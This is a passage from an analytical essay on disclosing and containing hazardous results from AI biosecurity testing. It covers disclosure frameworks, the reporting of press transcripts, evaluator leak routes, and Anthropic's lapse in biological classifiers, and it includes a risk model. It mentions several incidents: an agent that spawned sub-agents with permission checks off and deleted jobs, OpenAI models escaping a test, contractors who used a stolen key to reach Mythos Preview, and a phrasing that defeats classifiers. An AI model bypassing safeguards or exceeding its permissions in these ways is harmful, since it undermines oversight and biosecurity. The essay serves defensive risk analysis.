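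SecureBio also gives developers only summary scores, not results for each question, and withholds the answers to its private tests, so that they can't tune a model to particular questions. It keeps another set of questions that no outside organisation sees, and compares a model's scores on these with its scores on the shared questions. A model that does much better on the shared questions may have learned the answers in training.

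Neither approach settles whether to publish at all. Under *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, a research team answers 26 questions in two forms. It completes a short form with the project proposal and a longer one within eight weeks of starting, or by the project's midpoint if that is sooner. It repeats both before publication, in case the work has created unexpected hazards. The team scores the likelihood and the consequences of harm from 1 to 5, and a grid converts the averages into one of four outcomes: publish normally, publish without hazardous details such as methods, share the results only with people who need them, or do not do the research.

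The scores look more precise than they are. RAND's researchers warn that the grid groups events with a 0.01 percent chance together with events that are 100 times more likely, at 1 percent. They recommend extra care with unlikely disasters, which make up most of the risk in this field. Their process also leaves every decision to the organisation's own leaders, who may ask independent reviewers for advice but don't have to follow it. This is a serious weakness for an AI developer, because its leaders may want to release the model.

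### Reporting one finding about Heron

Suppose the developer of Heron, the fictional model from earlier, has run its small hazardous exercise. Six experts judged 40 designs for the one stage in doubt and found nine workable, more than the limit of four the developer had set. During the exercise, an evaluator also noticed that a certain way of asking got similar answers from the version with its classifiers on.

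The developer starts with RAND's forms. It completed the first one before the exercise, so it already has a plan for storing the designs. Suppose the final scores place the finding in the third group, which means sharing the results only with people who need them. If the developer applied this rule to everything, customers and the public would have no explanation for a restricted release. The rule would also keep very little secret, because the developer had promised to limit Heron to vetted customers if it crossed the threshold, so anyone who sees the restriction can infer the result.

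The Forum's tiers work better here because they separate the conclusion from the details.

| Part of the finding | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| Heron exceeded a limit set beforehand, in a test with six experts, 40 designs and no safeguards | The public |
| Full threat scenario, elicitation methods and breakdown of scores | A government AI institute and a few trusted researchers |
| The way of asking that defeats the classifiers | The developer's safeguards team and the institute |
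| The nine workable designs | Nobody by default; one outside checker may read them in the secure environment |

Most of McCaslin and colleagues' criteria apply to expert exercises, although they were not written for them. The developer also reports how often the judges agreed and when it set the limit, and includes one heavily redacted design. The institute confirms in writing that it has seen the withheld material and that the public summary is accurate. If SecureBio had run the exercise, it would also publish its own report and explain whether the redactions affect the conclusion.

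The flaw in the classifiers is different because the developer can repair it. The developer delays the release until the fix works, and the institute tests the fix. The developer can then say publicly that testers found a way past the classifiers and that the flaw is fixed. It still doesn't describe the method, because the method might work on another company's model.

### Controlled access to dangerous data

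Some results are too dangerous to publish but too useful to withhold from everyone. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) mentions a 2025 study in *Science* of the software that DNA suppliers use to spot dangerous orders. AI tools produced thousands of variants of hazardous sequences that the software did not detect, and the researchers suggested a fix. Suppliers needed the details to improve their screening, but someone trying to order dangerous DNA could have used them to evade it.

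The study came from the Microsoft-led Paraphrase Project. The researchers published the finding but placed the sensitive data and code with IBBIS, a biosecurity non-profit. IBBIS reviews each applicant's identity and purpose and releases material in tiers according to how hazardous it is. Other scientists can therefore check the work without the journal printing the sequences, and the researchers don't have to judge every request themselves.

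This is a good model for AI tests, with some limits. The project's legitimate users were obvious, because DNA suppliers had a specific flaw to fix. Fewer people have a good reason to read a transcript about a weapon, and most of them could do their work with the scores alone. An approved user can also leak the material or remember it, so the custodian should release the least hazardous tier needed to answer the applicant's question. A custodian could hold Heron's nine designs on these terms, and might never need to release them.

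### Why software flaws are easier to disclose

Software security has a well-established procedure called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, and the two agree on when to publish it, often about 90 days later. The maker uses that time to write and distribute a patch. If the maker ignores the report, the finder can publish anyway, which gives the maker a reason to act.

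Testing teams should follow the same procedure when a model finds an unknown flaw in real software. OpenAI's models found such a flaw when they escaped from their test. Publication still carries some risk after the patch comes out, because attackers can study the patch to find the flaw and then target users who haven't installed it. But the danger lasts a limited time, and afterwards the public has safer software and a full account of the problem.

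Biology has no real equivalent of a software maker that can patch a flaw. Nobody maintains the human immune system, and a vaccine or treatment can take years to develop. When a software maker misses a disclosure deadline, publication puts pressure on it to fix the flaw, but publishing a route to a biological weapon after 90 days would endanger everyone without pressing any particular organisation to act.

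Some of the systems around biology have makers who can fix them. A DNA supplier can update its screening software, and an AI developer can retrain a model or improve its classifiers. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that evaluators could share a specific weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a preset time such as 12 months. Waiting for the fix is much better than waiting for a set date, because an unfixed weakness is no safer to share after a year.

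Fixes to AI models are also less complete than software patches. The biologist Kevin Esvelt told The New York Times that Anthropic had changed Claude's filters so that it would refuse to discuss a particular threat to agriculture. When the newspaper asked Claude about the threat, it refused but suggested switching to an earlier version, which gave details. Anthropic said it had deliberately designed Claude to suggest this because older models were less likely to provide harmful information. An evaluator who reports a weakness should therefore ask which versions the fix covers. If anyone can download the model, the developer can't recall the copies already in use.

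### Experts who showed their transcripts to a newspaper

The New York Times article appeared in April 2026 and set off a wider argument about secrecy. Experts, including some who had worked as testers for AI companies, had given the newspaper more than a dozen conversations in which chatbots discussed obtaining, making or spreading biological weapons.

David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, said he had tested a chatbot for one company before its release. It explained how to make a known pathogen resist treatment and how to release it in a public place, including points he had not thought to ask about. The company added some safeguards afterwards, but he considered them inadequate.

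Relman asked the newspaper not to name the pathogen or print other specifics because they might inspire an attack. He did not name the chatbot because he had signed a confidentiality agreement. Withholding the chatbot's name might also protect the public if the product is still easy to misuse, but the agreement would have required it even if the company had completely solved the problem. Without the name, customers and regulators who read the article cannot ask the company what it did about the warning.

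Esvelt, who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, shared conversations with named products and withheld others he thought too dangerous. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI replied that the chats did not contain enough detail for someone to cause harm. Google added that its own biologists had found its chats harmless and based on public information. Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic said that producing plausible text was very different from giving someone what they would need to act.

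Readers can't settle this disagreement without the transcripts. The newspaper showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity, and those it quoted gave some support to each side. Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University found some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a specialist in biological weapons, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists, who often find making a virus easier than turning it into a weapon. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai, doubted that an amateur could build a virus but worried about experienced people using AI.

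This was a useful check on the companies, but it was much less careful than a formal test. The article includes no scores and no comparison with what the same people could have found through a search engine. Neither side was neutral, since the companies were defending their products and the newspaper, as it disclosed, was suing OpenAI over copyright.

The case against sharing the transcripts is that it exposed more people to them and revealed to the public which products had given which kinds of help. Esvelt and other scientists worried that such articles could guide attackers. The newspaper left out the instructions but created an attention hazard by naming some of the methods, including one that Kuhn singled out as useful for planning.

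The case for sharing is that private warnings had not been enough. Relman had told the company about the problem and was dissatisfied with its response. Esvelt argued that companies can't fix dangers that no expert has pointed out to them, and he hoped public attention would make them act. Google said its newest models no longer answered the more serious questions, including a request for a protocol to make a virus that had once caused a pandemic. It is unclear whether the newspaper's enquiries contributed to that change, but they led Google to state it publicly, so others can test the claim.

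### Telling a leak from accountability

A signed agreement is a poor guide to whether a disclosure is harmful, because the company writes it before anyone knows what the test will find. Better guides are what the evaluator revealed and whether the recipients could do anything about the problem. Giving a stranger a working plan is a leak even if no contract forbids it. An evaluator who tells a regulator that a named product produces such plans is holding the company accountable, even if doing so breaches a contract and risks a lawsuit.

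By this standard, Relman's account mostly served accountability, since it revealed a failure and almost nothing an attacker could use. The shared transcripts are harder to classify. The reporters needed some evidence to take the claims seriously, but a few redacted passages and a written assessment from each expert might have been enough. The full text could then have gone only to the specialists who had to judge it.

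Evaluators would have less reason to approach a newspaper if they had another way to challenge a developer. The confidentiality agreement could set one up, using coordinated disclosure as a model:

1. The evaluator reports the problem to the developer, which has a fixed time to respond, such as 30 days.
2. If the evaluator thinks the response is inadequate, they can take the complaint to an outside body named in the agreement. That body reads the relevant transcript in the secure evaluation environment, so no new copy leaves it.
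3. The outside body repeats the test on the current version of the product and decides whether the fix works.
4. It publishes the name of the product, the general type of problem and whether the developer has fixed it. It does not publish the prompts or answers.

Naming a product that still gives dangerous help would send attackers to it, but saying nothing would reward the developer for delay. The outside body could first warn the regulator and give the developer a short final deadline. If the product is not yet on sale, the regulator may be able to delay the release, and publication can wait. If it is already public, the body should publish the name once the deadline passes, because determined attackers can test the product themselves, while customers and lawmakers would otherwise not know about the problem.

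The arrangement depends on an outside body with enough experts and some independence. The New York Times reports that the Trump administration has reduced its oversight of AI risks, and that several senior biosecurity experts left the executive branch in 2025 without being replaced. The White House replied that staff on the National Security Council and at several agencies were still working on biodefence. An evaluator who doubts that one government will act should have another option, so the agreement could name two bodies, such as CAISI and AISI, and let the evaluator choose.

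## How evaluators leak, and how much risk remains

The experts who showed their transcripts to The New York Times wanted to make AI products safer. Evaluators can also leak dangerous material through malice, coercion or carelessness, and a control that stops one of these may not stop the others. Residual risk is the likelihood and severity of harm once all the controls are in place. It depends on how many people have access, how much of the material each person can reach, and what they could do with it.

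### Routes out of a test

| Route | Controls that help most | What gets past them |
|---|---|---|
| A malign person gets hired | Vetting, small teams | Someone with real qualifications and a clean record |
| A trusted person turns, or somebody coerces them | Repeated checks, reports from colleagues, compartments | A change that nobody notices, or that comes after the contract ends |
| Someone is careless | Managed devices, export limits | Conversation |
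| Someone shares access | Named accounts, expiring keys, approved devices | An evaluator who relays a friend's questions by hand |
| Someone discloses on principle | An outside body that hears complaints | An evaluator who distrusts that body |
| Everyone keeps what they learned | Showing each person less | Whatever they have already read |

A malign person can hide easily in a job that involves asking for dangerous help, because their questions look like everyone else's. Anthropic's experience with ordinary users illustrates how hard it is to judge intent from a log. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* describes a September 2026 report in which the company identified about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning activity over 30 days. Five of the report's case studies involved working scientists who had evaded regional restrictions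 and disguised the purpose of their research. Anthropic blocked them, as CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) also reports, but could not be certain that they intended harm. An evaluator doesn't need to disguise dangerous questions, so a supervisor can mostly notice only those outside the assignment. A narrow written assignment therefore makes a malign evaluator easier to catch.

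An evaluator who decides to leak only after being vetted may have passed every check honestly. Requiring two people to approve an action is a common defence against such insiders. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a post on a cybersecurity blog, lists two-party approval among the controls on access to Anthropic's model weights, although the company's current security standard isn't intended to stop sophisticated insiders. Two-party approval protects transcripts less well, because a second person can help decide who opens one but can't stop that reader from passing on what it says.

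Carelessness now includes mistakes with AI agents acting for a person. ai.rud.is describes an Anthropic employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources, while nobody was logging the employee's AI use. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned of the problem only because of the deletion. If the agent had copied a transcript to the wrong place, nothing would have visibly broken. Evaluators' agents therefore need the same export limits as the evaluators.

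In the best-known case of testers sharing access, a group of artists testing OpenAI's unreleased video generator, Sora, put a tool online in November 2024 that let anyone use it. They were protesting what they saw as unpaid publicity work for the company. OpenAI suspended the testers' access within hours. A channel for safety complaints would not have prevented this leak. The artists' grievance was about how OpenAI treated them, so giving testers fair pay and honest terms also helps prevent leaks.

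None of these controls erases what an evaluator remembers. A developer can close an account, erase a laptop and destroy the key to a log, but the evaluator still knows roughly what the model suggested and whether it would have worked. People probably forget quantities and the order of steps sooner than ideas, so forgetting gives some protection when the danger is in the details. It gives much less when the idea itself is dangerous, because a specialist who remembers which route looked promising can work out many of the details again. Compartments, early stopping and automated grading limit what people remember only because they act before anyone reads the text.

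### Eleven months without biological classifiers

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) disclosed a failure that gave a very large workforce the kind of access that developers normally reserve for a few evaluators. These workers provided human feedback for training by chatting with a model and rating its answers. Few of them had the job of testing for dangerous knowledge.

In May 2025 Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that until April 2026 these classifiers did not run on any traffic through the human-feedback platforms. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models as well as rate answers.

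The cause was a software setting that Anthropic meant only for internal use. It switched off the logging of the classifiers' alerts as well as the blocking. No alert could reach a reviewer, so the only way to find a dangerous exchange later was to search the raw transcripts.

Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted these workers. Anthropic says many of the vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 is the lower of Anthropic's two danger levels and concerns known chemical and biological weapons. According to The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that before April 2026 a threat actor could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, for example in a red-teaming role.

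Anthropic had a stricter procedure for people it deliberately exempted from the classifiers. In a May 2025 account of its safeguards, Anthropic said it manually vetted these users, checking whether their organisations were legitimate, whether they complied with its policies and how well they protected information. The flag gave about 50,000 people a similar exemption without this vetting.

A daily automated check could have revealed the failure much sooner. Software would go through each platform that reaches a model and send a harmless prompt that should set off the classifier. If an answer came back, or no alert appeared in the log, the platform would close until somebody found out why. A sealed network can be tested the same way, by trying to get out of it.

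### What the review found and could have missed

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 examine every message the workers had sent during the affected period and flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same platforms. Of the remaining 440, all but 62 came from red-teaming exercises.

Staff read all 62, and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. According to The Next Web, they found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations could have had either a harmless or a harmful purpose. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

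The review is reasonable evidence that nobody openly used the platforms to plan an attack, but weaker evidence about a careful attacker, especially one in a red-teaming job. Staff read 30 of the 378 flagged transcripts from red-teaming. Even if none of the 30 showed misuse, as many as about 34 of the 378 could have involved misuse without making that result surprising. By Anthropic's own account, a threat actor could probably have got a red-teaming job, and the job would also have given them an innocent explanation for every dangerous question. Reading all 378 transcripts would have taken a few people perhaps a week or two. It would also have exposed them to more hazardous text, but these were the transcripts most likely to hide a real attacker.

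The short conversations also offer only limited reassurance, because a worker could have spread one project over dozens of them, each fairly innocent. The 50,000 people had 133 million exchanges over eleven months, an average of 2,660 each, or about eight a day. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic wants to keep customers' data for 30 days partly because the steps towards a biological weapon may look harmful only when read together. That is also a reason to group the human-feedback transcripts by worker before scoring them.

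One conversation may sometimes give an attacker enough help. Anthropic argues in its risk report that sustained interaction adds more risk than a single exchange. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a newsletter commentary on that report, agrees in general but points out that an attacker may be stuck on only one or a few problems, which a single answer could solve. Such an attacker might ask only a short technical question that doesn't mention weapons, and a classifier that checks questions would have little to flag.

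The value of a clean result depends on how often the software catches misuse. Suppose a worker had three dangerous conversations. If the software flags 80 percent of such conversations, the chance of missing all three is under 1 percent. If the worker disguises the purpose and the software flags only 20 percent, that chance rises to about 51 percent. A search can also miss whole sets of transcripts, as Anthropic's first scan of its cyber tests did. No search of transcripts could show what workers copied by hand, told other people or remembered.

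The Next Web quotes Anthropic as saying that the discovery points to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". That warning matters more than the absence of known harm. The gap lasted eleven months at a company that publishes more about its safeguards than most, so other developers may have gaps they have not found or have not disclosed.

### How the risk ratings changed

Press accounts describe the new rating differently. According to The Next Web, Anthropic now says the chemical and biological risk from its models in February 2026 was low, although it had called the risk very low in its February report. Anthropic had not considered the human-feedback platforms as a source of risk in that report. The French technology site Clubic (2026) describes a change from "very low" to "low but not negligible".

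The accounts are compatible. thezvi says the correction of the February rating is in section 4.6.1 of the new report, and separately reports that Anthropic now summarizes biological risk as "low, but not negligible". ai.rud.is adds that the correction applies to known weapons. The rating for new kinds of weapon stayed at low, with substantial uncertainty.

Anthropic changed a separate rating from very low to low in the same report. That rating covers catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests, which were unrelated to the missing biological classifiers.

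These labels have no numbers, so a move from "very low" to "low" could mean that the estimated risk doubled or that it rose tenfold. The correction still shows that a company can discover a year-old hole in its controls and have to revise a published safety assessment. Readers of any developer's risk rating should allow for such holes.

### A key to Mythos Preview

In a separate incident affecting the same platforms, a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key, which they used to reach models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, which was not open to the public. The Next Web reports that the route stayed open for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for about two of them, with no classifiers blocking biological content.

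Anthropic learned of the problem in April 2026 from an outside report. The company contained the incident within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. Nobody took model weights, reached customer data or breached Anthropic's core networks. According to ai.rud.is, the contractors' access ran through the vendor environment, which is separate from the service Anthropic's customers use. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low.

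The response was fast, but detection was poor. Even an instant response would have shortened the two weeks of access to Mythos Preview by less than half of one percent, and the access might have lasted much longer if the outsider had said nothing. Expiring keys might not have solved this, since people who can exploit a flaw to get one key may be able to get the next. A better control would have been an alert whenever a vendor's account called a model outside its contract, which software can detect without reading any conversations.

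Distillation, which worries thezvi most, may have been a greater danger than biological misuse. In distillation, someone collects a model's answers and uses them to train another model, which could acquire some of the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic's definition of a successful distillation attack requires about 10,000 or more transcripts. A program could collect that many in two weeks by sending one request every two minutes. Each key therefore needs a limit on total requests, even when every request is harmless.

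### From one person's risk to a workforce's

Suppose each person with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing it in a given year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* people misuses it that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is each person's chance. That gives about 0.5 percent for 50 people, 9.5 percent for 1,000 and 99 percent for 50,000.

The figure of 1 in 10,000 is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the real figure. It can't be calculated from Anthropic's 35 concerning research efforts, because they involve an unknown number of people out of an unknown total, and some or all of them may have been legitimate. The table shows how much the answer depends on the assumed figure.

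| Yearly chance per person | 50 people | 1,000 people | 50,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.9% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 9.5% | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.05% | 1% | 39% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 0.1% | 4.9% |

The risk is fairly low in every row for a team of 50. For 50,000 people, it is serious unless misuse is extremely rare, and no developer has the evidence to show that misuse is that rare.

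Anthropic's review offers a weak test of the 1 in 10,000 figure. At that rate, between four and five of the 50,000 workers would have misused their access during the eleven months. If the review would have caught 80 percent of them, the chance of finding none was under 3 percent, which would suggest that the true rate is lower. If it would have caught only 20 percent, that chance was about 40 percent, and finding none is little evidence of a lower rate. Workers who did not know that the classifiers were off may also have had no reason to attempt misuse.

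These figures cover one year, but evaluators remember what they read for much longer. If 50 people keep useful knowledge for 20 years and their yearly chance of misuse stays constant, the total risk is 9.5 percent, the same as for 1,000 people in one year. This matters most in biology, where the material stays dangerous longest.

People don't always act independently. Vendor staff may share a trick with colleagues, as several contractors apparently did with the API key, and a hostile group could place more than one person with the same weakly screened vendor. If misuse always happened in groups of five, and the average number of people involved stayed the same, the chance of any misuse would drop from 99 to 63 percent among 50,000 people, and from 9.5 to 2 percent among 1,000. But each case would be worse, because five people working together may be able to combine what they know from different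 compartments.

**The calculation assumes that everyone has equal access.** In a well-compartmented test, most evaluators see only one stage of a plan or harmless proxy tasks. The human-feedback platforms came closer to equal access, because anyone who could hold an open conversation could ask about anything. If working classifiers had left only 500 of the 50,000 workers able to get dangerous answers, the chance of misuse would have dropped from 99 percent to about 5 percent.

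**Capability to act.** Someone who misuses a model still has to obtain materials, do the laboratory work and avoid the police. Few contractors who rate chatbot answers could do this, whereas a virologist who judges weapon plans might. Suppose 1 percent of the 50,000 workers have the necessary skills, compared with all of a team of 50 experts. The chance that at least one capable person misuses their access is then about 5 percent for the workers and 0.5 percent for the experts. The larger group now has ten times as many expected cases, compared with 1,000 times as many in the simple calculation. Comparing group sizes alone therefore understates the risk from a small expert team relative to a large general workforce. The scientists in Anthropic's case studies show that people with the right skills do ask AI models about dangerous biology, whatever their reasons.

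### How much one leak would add

The remaining risk depends on both the chance of misuse and the harm that one leak could do. That harm, like the danger grades, depends on what an attacker could get without the leak.

Leaked access is usually worse than a leaked document. Someone with a working key can ask about their own problem, describe what went wrong and ask again, while a transcript contains only answers to someone else's questions. The difference is greatest when skilled people use strong models. Anthropic believes that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced threat actors, even though it judges that the model does not reach the company's threshold for new kinds of weapon. Hong's trial gives less reason to worry about beginners, at least with models from mid-2025.

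Answers from downloadable AI models also count as public information, so a leaked answer adds little if anyone can get the same one from such a model. According to ai.rud.is, the freely available GLM 5.3 is as capable as Mythos 5, but this is one blogger's opinion in a discussion of cyber risk. Developers should compare the models on the particular task, because a downloadable model can be nearly as good at writing software and much worse at biology. They should also repeat the comparison over time, because a leak that matters today may add almost nothing once a public model can give the same answer.

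Even with good information, estimates of harm are very uncertain. thezvi reports Anthropic's estimates for the development of weapons much worse than COVID-19. The company puts the chance that a given well-resourced group tries to develop one at 1 to 10 percent, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1 to 10 percent, and the chance that somebody then uses the weapon, on purpose or by accident, at 5 to 20 percent per decade. The overall estimates run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which matches these ranges if there are about ten such groups. thezvi thinks several inputs are too low, especially for accidental release.

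The highest of those overall estimates is 400 times the lowest. An estimate of how much one leaked transcript would add to the total is probably at least as uncertain. Developers can still rank leaks with some confidence, and should put most of their effort into preventing the worst ones.

### Compared with not testing

A developer can avoid all of these leaks by not testing, but it would then have to decide about the model without knowing what it can do. Whether skipping the tests is safer depends on the decision. Suppose a model will have 100 million users, and ten of them would try to use it for an attack in the first year. As with Heron, there is a 15 percent chance that the model could give them serious help. A hazardous test would recognise a dangerous model 90 percent of the time, and the developer would then block the help completely.

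Without the test, an average of 1.5 attackers get serious help (0.15 × 10). With it, the average is 0.15, so the test prevents 1.35 cases. If 50 evaluators each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of misuse, the test adds an average of 0.00075 cases, counting only the situations in which the model is dangerous. The test therefore prevents 1,800 times as many cases as it adds. Evaluators may be far more capable than ordinary attackers, but even if each case of misuse by an evaluator is 100 times as harmful, the test prevents 18 times as much harm as it adds. Evaluators' memories last for more than a year, but a public release also lasts that long.

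The weakest assumption is that the developer would otherwise release the model without protection. The developer could instead assume the model is dangerous and block most biology questions from the start. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it was concerned about abilities that could be used for both good and harm. If a developer would do this anyway, a hazardous test prevents far fewer cases and could fail the rule that a test must be able to change a decision. But the block stops legitimate biologists from using the model, and the developer would need some testing to know whether the block works or when it could be safely relaxed.

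Past tests have changed decisions. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it introduced stronger protections because, as scores improved, it could no longer confidently rule out that its best models would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons. In cybersecurity, ai.rud.is reports that tests before release led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5 from general use until a version with broader classifiers was ready. These examples are stronger evidence for testing in general than for the most hazardous tests, because safer tests are often enough to show that a developer can't rule out a danger.

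The same numbers suggest that keeping an expert team very small usually adds more risk than it removes. With the hundredfold adjustment, each additional evaluator adds the equivalent of 0.0015 cases, while raising the test's chance of recognising a dangerous model by one percentage point prevents 0.015. An extra expert is therefore worth including if they raise that chance by more than 0.1 percentage points. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that the evaluations of Mythos 5.1 may have involved fewer than ten experts. A team of that size could probably grow considerably before the risk of leaks outweighed the better evidence. Each extra expert helps less as the team grows, though, and a thirtieth virologist may notice nothing new.

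None of this justifies what happened on the human-feedback platforms. With 50,000 people and no adjustment for expertise, the same calculation gives an average of 0.75 added cases, more than half the number a good test prevents. Those workers also weren't testing whether the models were dangerous, so their unprotected access produced almost no safety evidence. Nearly all of them could have done the same work with the biological classifiers on.
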